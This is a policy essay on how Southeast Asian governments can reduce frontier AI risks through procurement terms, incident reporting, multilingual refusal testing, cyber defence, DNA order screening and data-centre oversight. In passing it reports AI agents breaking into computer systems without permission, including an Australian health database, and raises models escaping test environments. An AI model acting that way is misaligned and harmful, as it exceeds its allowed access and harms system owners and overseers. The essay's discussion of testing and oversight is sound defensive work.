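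All this is a strong argument against trying to regulate training from Southeast Asia, but a weaker one against trying to reduce harm, because the harm a model does also depends on its target. In April, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a weakness and build an attack from months to hours, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026). If a hospital installs security fixes once a month, a flaw stays open for an average of about 15 days after its fix comes out. That delay was tolerable when attackers needed months, but it is too long if they need only hours. Installing fixes within two days would remove most of the danger, and the hospital would not need any developer's permission to do it.

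### Conditions on sale and procurement

A regulator with no power over a foreign AI developer can usually regulate the developer's customers. Kashyap recommends this approach and gives Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), as an example. In 2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices. MAS cannot fine a bank for departing from these practices, but it can consider them when it inspects the bank, and it may scrutinize the bank more closely if the result is poor.

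Kashyap wants customers to write four terms into their contracts: advance notice when the model changes, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspections, and a right to suspend use. The terms are meant to stop AI from making bad decisions about loans and medical care, but they could also help with frontier risks. For example, a bank in Bangkok would want to know if its supplier's newest model had escaped its test environment. To require that report, the incident clause would have to cover unreleased models, because an ordinary clause would cover only the service the bank pays for.

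Governments are large customers themselves. In June 2026 the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) agreed to a multi-year collaboration with Google Cloud on AI and cybersecurity across government agencies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Google Cloud ink pact for AI, cybersecurity for gov't services* (2026). Governments should ask for such terms before signing, because a threat to leave is not very believable after agencies have moved their records and trained their staff on one company's products.

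Conditions on the sale of AI systems would protect private customers too. Vietnam already requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to keep a local contact point, and Thailand's draft act would allow licensing. But how well a licence protects customers depends on the tests behind it, and neither country has a public body that can run them.

A supplier might refuse. Kashyap points out that a refusal does not prove the model is unsafe, but it limits what the customer can verify, so the customer should test more, use the model for fewer tasks or do without it. A large bank could realistically do this, but a provincial clinic lacks the testers and bargaining power and would need the health ministry to negotiate for it.

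Procurement contracts cannot bind attackers or developers with no customers in the country, so procurement is more useful against faults in widely used models than against deliberate misuse.

### What suppliers could disclose

Governments of countries that import AI models need to know what a model can do and what has gone wrong with it, and developers have this information. Kashyap suggests that governments ask about capabilities using the documentation template in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Developers that have filled it in for Europe could send the same answers to Vietnam or Indonesia with little extra work.

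Governments need to hear about incidents much faster. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database in June, and in October Singapore and other countries pressed the AI companies for quicker reports. Shanmugam said the companies generally showed "an attitude of cooperation" (CNA, *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*, 2026), but each company still decides what to report and when. Singapore's proposed incident-reporting pilot would also be voluntary.

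A narrow legal duty would be better. A country could require any developer with paying customers there to tell the national cybersecurity agency within, say, 72 hours of learning that a model had entered a computer system in the country without permission.

It would miss incidents that the developer has not noticed. Anthropic, for example, did not notice the earliest of its models' break-ins for months. A company that publishes a model's weights usually cannot see what people do with the copies. Tan Kiat How, Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development, was therefore right to tell MPs that the country "cannot wait for others to tell us" (AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026)).

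### Shared testing in regional languages

Southeast Asia has an advantage over California in testing models in the region's languages. Kashyap observes that a model's results on English data don't show how well it handles Thai medical notes or loan files in Bahasa Indonesia. Testing its safeguards in English also doesn't show whether they work in these languages.

A shared test could be simple. Security specialists could write 200 dangerous requests, and native speakers could translate them into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Filipino and Khmer. Testers would give each version to the model several times and compare the refusal rates. If the model refused 98% of the requests in English but 80% in Khmer, the developer would know that it needed more training to refuse them in Khmer, and every country that uses the model would benefit from the fix. Singapore's multinational red-teaming challenge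 shows that experts from several countries can organise such work.

Language testing is one of the few things the region can offer AI developers in exchange for early access to their models. Developers have a reason to cooperate, because they can use the results to improve their products and may lack Khmer speakers with security training.

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help an ordinary user do harm, but not how much harm it could do with its safeguards off or whether it would escape from a test. They also have little value for a downloaded model, since the person who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. And nobody in the region can test a model that its developer shares only with chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

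### Cyber defence in 2026

Cyber defence is where the five governments did the most in 2026, although their AI strategies are a poor guide to it.

Singapore acted first. In its April advisory, CSA reported no signs that criminals were misusing frontier models, but recommended that organisations check their defences. On 5 May, it wrote to the boards of all owners of critical infrastructure. MAS also met the heads of the major financial institutions to discuss AI-enabled attacks (Oh, 2026, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*). MDDI told parliament that it had not yet seen AI agents carry out a whole attack on their own, but expected that they eventually would. The breach in Australia happened the next month.

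In July the government made part of its response binding. An updated code requires infrastructure owners in 11 sectors, including energy, water, healthcare and banking, to use an intrusion detection tool developed by the defence ministry's technology centre (Lee, 2026, *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats*). Entire boards, not just one knowledgeable director, must oversee cybersecurity. By the end of 2027, owners must also get the highest level of a national cybersecurity certificate for the office systems that support their operations. A second binding code, planned for later in 2026, would require owners that use cloud services to ensure their providers have adequate safeguards.

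These rules mean that Singapore has more than voluntary frameworks. Its AI documents impose no duties, but its cybersecurity law does, and officials said they tightened that law because of AI. For cyberattacks, at least, the government had assigned the risk to a security agency rather than overlooking it.

It is too early to know whether the measures work. CSA (2026) reported that phishing cases in Singapore fell by 21% in 2025, to about 4,800, while ransomware cases rose slightly, from 159 to 165. Those figures show no surge in AI-driven crime, but they predate Mythos. Ransomware hit smaller firms disproportionately, and the July code does not cover most of them. They can get government funding for up to 70% of the cost of security advice.

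Indonesia has mainly issued warnings. In August its cyber agency, BSSN, told the financial sector that AI was making attacks more automated, more personal and harder to tell from genuine messages (Harian Jogja's *BSSN* (2026)). In October it urged stronger defences during the emergency over PHP2Shell, a flaw that led agencies in several countries, including Singapore, to take websites offline while they applied fixes (Juwita (2026), *Cybersecurity agency urges stronger defenses as AI exposes new vulnerabilities*).

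BSSN issued another advisory on 8 November, and a day later the communications ministry sent three letters urging public bodies to check for weaknesses and prepare for incidents. The ministry listed familiar threats, such as phishing and defaced websites, but Deputy Minister Patria said separately that attackers around the world were using AI agents, according to Almira (2026), in *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber*. He added that the ministry was waiting for instructions from BSSN. BSSN has been running simulations, which are more useful than letters, but a ministry that has to wait for instructions will be slow to respond to an attack that takes hours.

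In the Philippines, the central bank asked financial firms in July to strengthen their controls because advanced AI was making attacks faster and easier to scale (Newsbytes.PH's *BSP tells financial firms to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026)). In September, after reported attacks on government systems, DICT and the national cybercrime centre ordered agencies and infrastructure operators to assess their risks and take urgent measures within 24 hours (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, CICC order 24-hour cyber checks after attacks on gov’t websites* (2026)). It isn't clear that those attacks used AI, but the order would be just as useful against attacks that did. The order is hard to carry out. VERA Files' *DICT hello anybody home* describes the national response team as a "skeleton crew" that loses its specialists to private companies and jobs abroad.

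Vietnam relied on legislation. Its new Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 July and merged the rules on cybersecurity and network information safety, according to EY's *Luật An ninh mạng số 116/2025/QH15* (2026). *Security in the AI Era*, from the Ministry of Public Security, discusses only in general terms the weaknesses that AI introduces as data systems become more connected.

Thailand has the least public evidence of a response to Mythos. On 1 May its computer emergency team passed on a report that Japan's financial sector was on alert over Mythos (ThaiCERT's *Cyber Threat News*). Thai agencies may have done far more in private.

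| Country | Strongest public step in 2026 | Who had to act | Explicitly about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Binding code, July | Owners of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Indonesia | Advisory and letters, November | Public bodies, by request | Not clearly |
| Philippines | 24-hour order, September | Agencies and infrastructure operators | Not clearly |
| Vietnam | Cybersecurity Law in force, July | Those covered by the law | Not clearly |
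| Thailand | News bulletin, May | Nobody | Yes |

Defenders also need access to good AI. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the costs of frontier AI may favour attackers, and that the medium-term risk depends partly on who can get the most advanced tools and the computing power to run them. It advises adopting frontier models quickly to find and fix flaws. Singapore's new cybersecurity strategy accordingly plans to use the "best available" models, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026).

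But Shanmugam also compared the most advanced AI security tools to powerful weapons, which governments do not hand to everyone. If developers take that advice, they will have to choose which defenders get the tools first. Singapore was not on Anthropic's list in May. Its government is building some of its own tools to avoid depending on any single outside party. Singapore's poorer neighbours would need to share those tools or negotiate for access.

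### Screening orders for DNA

Biological misuse requires different defences from cyberattacks. Someone could use a model to learn how to make a dangerous virus, but they would still need its genetic material to build it from scratch. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping.

An importing country can use this tool without an AI developer's help. It could require its universities and biotechnology firms to buy only from suppliers that screen, and require any domestic supplier to screen too. None of the five countries' AI strategies, drafts and laws appears to contain such a rule. Singapore, which has a sizeable biomedical industry, would be a sensible place to start.

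The screening has gaps. A determined buyer can split an order among several companies or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. AI can help design a sequence that works like a known toxin but differs enough to pass the comparison. A terrorist who already has a sample of a pathogen does not need to order its DNA. Screening is still worth having because it stops careless and less skilled attackers, who are also the people a helpful model would make more dangerous.

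### Oversight of large data centres

Southeast Asia's main role in advanced AI is hosting data centres. Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, both close to Singapore, have become sites for large ones. According to CSIS, Huawei and Alibaba have been investing in the region alongside Google and Microsoft. Singapore's digital minister expects regional capacity to triple between 2025 and 2030.

A data centre is much easier to regulate than a model because it needs land, water, a grid connection and permits, and its owner cannot move it once it is built. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. A government could therefore require operators to identify every customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power, record how many chips they use and for how long, and report unusual cases. Operators could do this without reading customers'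 data.

Such a rule might have revealed customers like the Chinese engineers who reportedly trained models in Malaysia on export-restricted chips. Thailand's cybersecurity agency published a narrower draft rule in July 2025, which would extend oversight to cloud and data-centre operators hosting data for critical infrastructure (Tilleke & Gibbins' *Major Draft Amendments to Thai Cybersecurity Act Released for Public Hearing* (2025)). The draft is designed to protect data and would help keep a hospital's records safe, but officials would not learn from it whether another customer in the same data centre was training a dangerous model.

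Customer checks have limits too. A developer can spread its work over several countries, hide behind a subsidiary or use a data centre outside the region. People can also adapt a published model for cyberattacks with far less computing power than it took to train, and a computing threshold low enough to catch them would also catch thousands of ordinary businesses. The checks would therefore help mainly with large training runs in the region.

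If Malaysia alone adopted it, some customers would move from Johor to Batam. CSIS warns that uneven oversight invites this kind of regulatory arbitrage. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would need roughly the same threshold, which they could agree on without waiting for the rest of ASEAN.

### Bargaining together

The same approach could work with developers. Phar and Li want ASEAN to build its own AI governance, but an ASEAN position needs eleven governments to agree. Three or four could start by putting the same incident clause in all their public contracts. A developer would have one form to fill in, and would risk losing several governments' business if it refused.

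Singapore's approach to the AI companies in October was a modest version of this, since several other countries made the same request. Governments would still be tempted to cheat. A ministry close to winning a billion-dollar data centre might quietly drop the clause, which would make other governments look unreasonable for keeping it. A published standard contract would make the omission harder to hide.

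Joint bargaining has the least power over companies that release their model weights for free. A Chinese developer whose weights Indonesian firms download has no government contract to lose. It might still want its models to work well in Indonesian, or to sell cloud services in Jakarta, but those are weak reasons to hold back a release.

### Lost investment, duplicated tests and scarce staff

The objection ministers will take most seriously is that rules drive investment away. It applies strongly to approval before release and to heavy duties on training, but much less to a duty to report break-ins. When Singapore planned its binding cloud code, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft worked with CSA on guides to complying with it. Binding security rules did not drive these companies away, but the duties fall on their customers, so the example does not prove that the companies would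 accept duties of their own.

Weak oversight can also deter investment. CSIS reported in 2025 that the US government was considering tighter limits on exports of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Data centres need these chips, so a government that can show who uses the chips in its country may attract more investors than one that cannot.

Companies also complain, reasonably, about repeating the same test in every country. Nobody gains if five small institutes each try to copy Britain's simulated company network. They should accept the British results and spend their own money on what foreign testers will not cover, such as regional languages and the systems that run local ports and power grids. But a foreign institute can stop publishing, or test a model only after release. Two or three people in each capital who can read the results critically would at least notice when that happened.

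Such people are scarce, which is a reason for the Philippines and Indonesia to add a few posts to their cybersecurity agencies rather than create separate AI inspectorates. Cybersecurity staff would also be useful when no model has escaped.
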